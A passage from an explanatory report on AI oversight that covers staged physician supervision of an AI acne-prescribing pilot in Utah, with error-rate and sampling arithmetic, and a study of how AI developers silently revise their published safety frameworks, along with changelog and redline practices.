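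Waymo and Anthropic discovered these failures in systems already in wide use. A provider can also start with a small release and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

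By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 prescriptions with no recorded errors, and 0.6% after 500. These figures cover only errors that a physician would recognise from the file, and they assume that later patients resemble earlier ones.

The weekly sample has to catch any later deterioration. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate rises to 5%, each sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, so the physician will probably notice within two weeks. If it rises to 0.5%, the chance is about 10% a week, and the physician will take about ten weeks on average to find an error. A larger sample after every software update would help, since that is when old results are least reliable.

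The number of patients alone is a weak reason to loosen supervision. A safer rule would also set a maximum number of errors for each stage and require full review again if the AI exceeded it.

### Changes that nobody announces

Providers can also change the document without changing the system. The best evidence on this comes from safety frameworks, in which AI developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

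Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, when it applies or how binding it is. The next step was to read the developer's own account of the revision and ask whether a reader would learn from it that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. For eight pairs the developer had published such an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 went unmentioned and 134 were only partly announced, usually because the developer named a general class of commitments. This gives two rates:

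strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%.

The four remaining pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account at all.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. When developers published an account of their changes, they failed to identify 70% of these by the strict measure, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from a threshold for how far AI may speed up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write such announcements may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

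The lenient figure is safer to quote than the strict one. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or partly announced, but mostly agreed about whether the developer had mentioned it at all. The strict rate also depends on how changes are counted, and falls to 49% if each section of a framework counts once.

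Current rules don't prevent silent changes. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general paragraph. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

A *redline*, a marked-up copy showing all additions and deletions, would help readers find changes that a written summary misses. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions. The redline that Zhu checked marked all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, which had 86 material changes.

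An auditor needs both the old texts and the *changelog*, the provider's list of what it changed. Anthropic's changelog for a separate compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the list. With only the old texts, an auditor can find every edit but not the reason for it. Version numbers don't guarantee that a text is unchanged. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or address, two of them with material changes.

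For the X-ray tool, a useful line in the changelog could read:

> On 14 October 2026, we updated the miss rate for version 2.3 in patients without a chest drain from 25% to 35%. The old rate came from our own test (50 of 200), and the new rate comes from all 50 hospitals from January to September (350 of 1,000). The limitation is worse than we stated, and we will notify customers on 16 October.

An auditor can use the saved texts and the failure reports to check how long the provider took to warn its customers after recognising the problem. The auditor can also look for entries that disappeared. If the instructions for version 2.4 no longer mention that the tool is untested on patients lying down, the provider should be able to produce a report of tests on such patients that predates the deletion.
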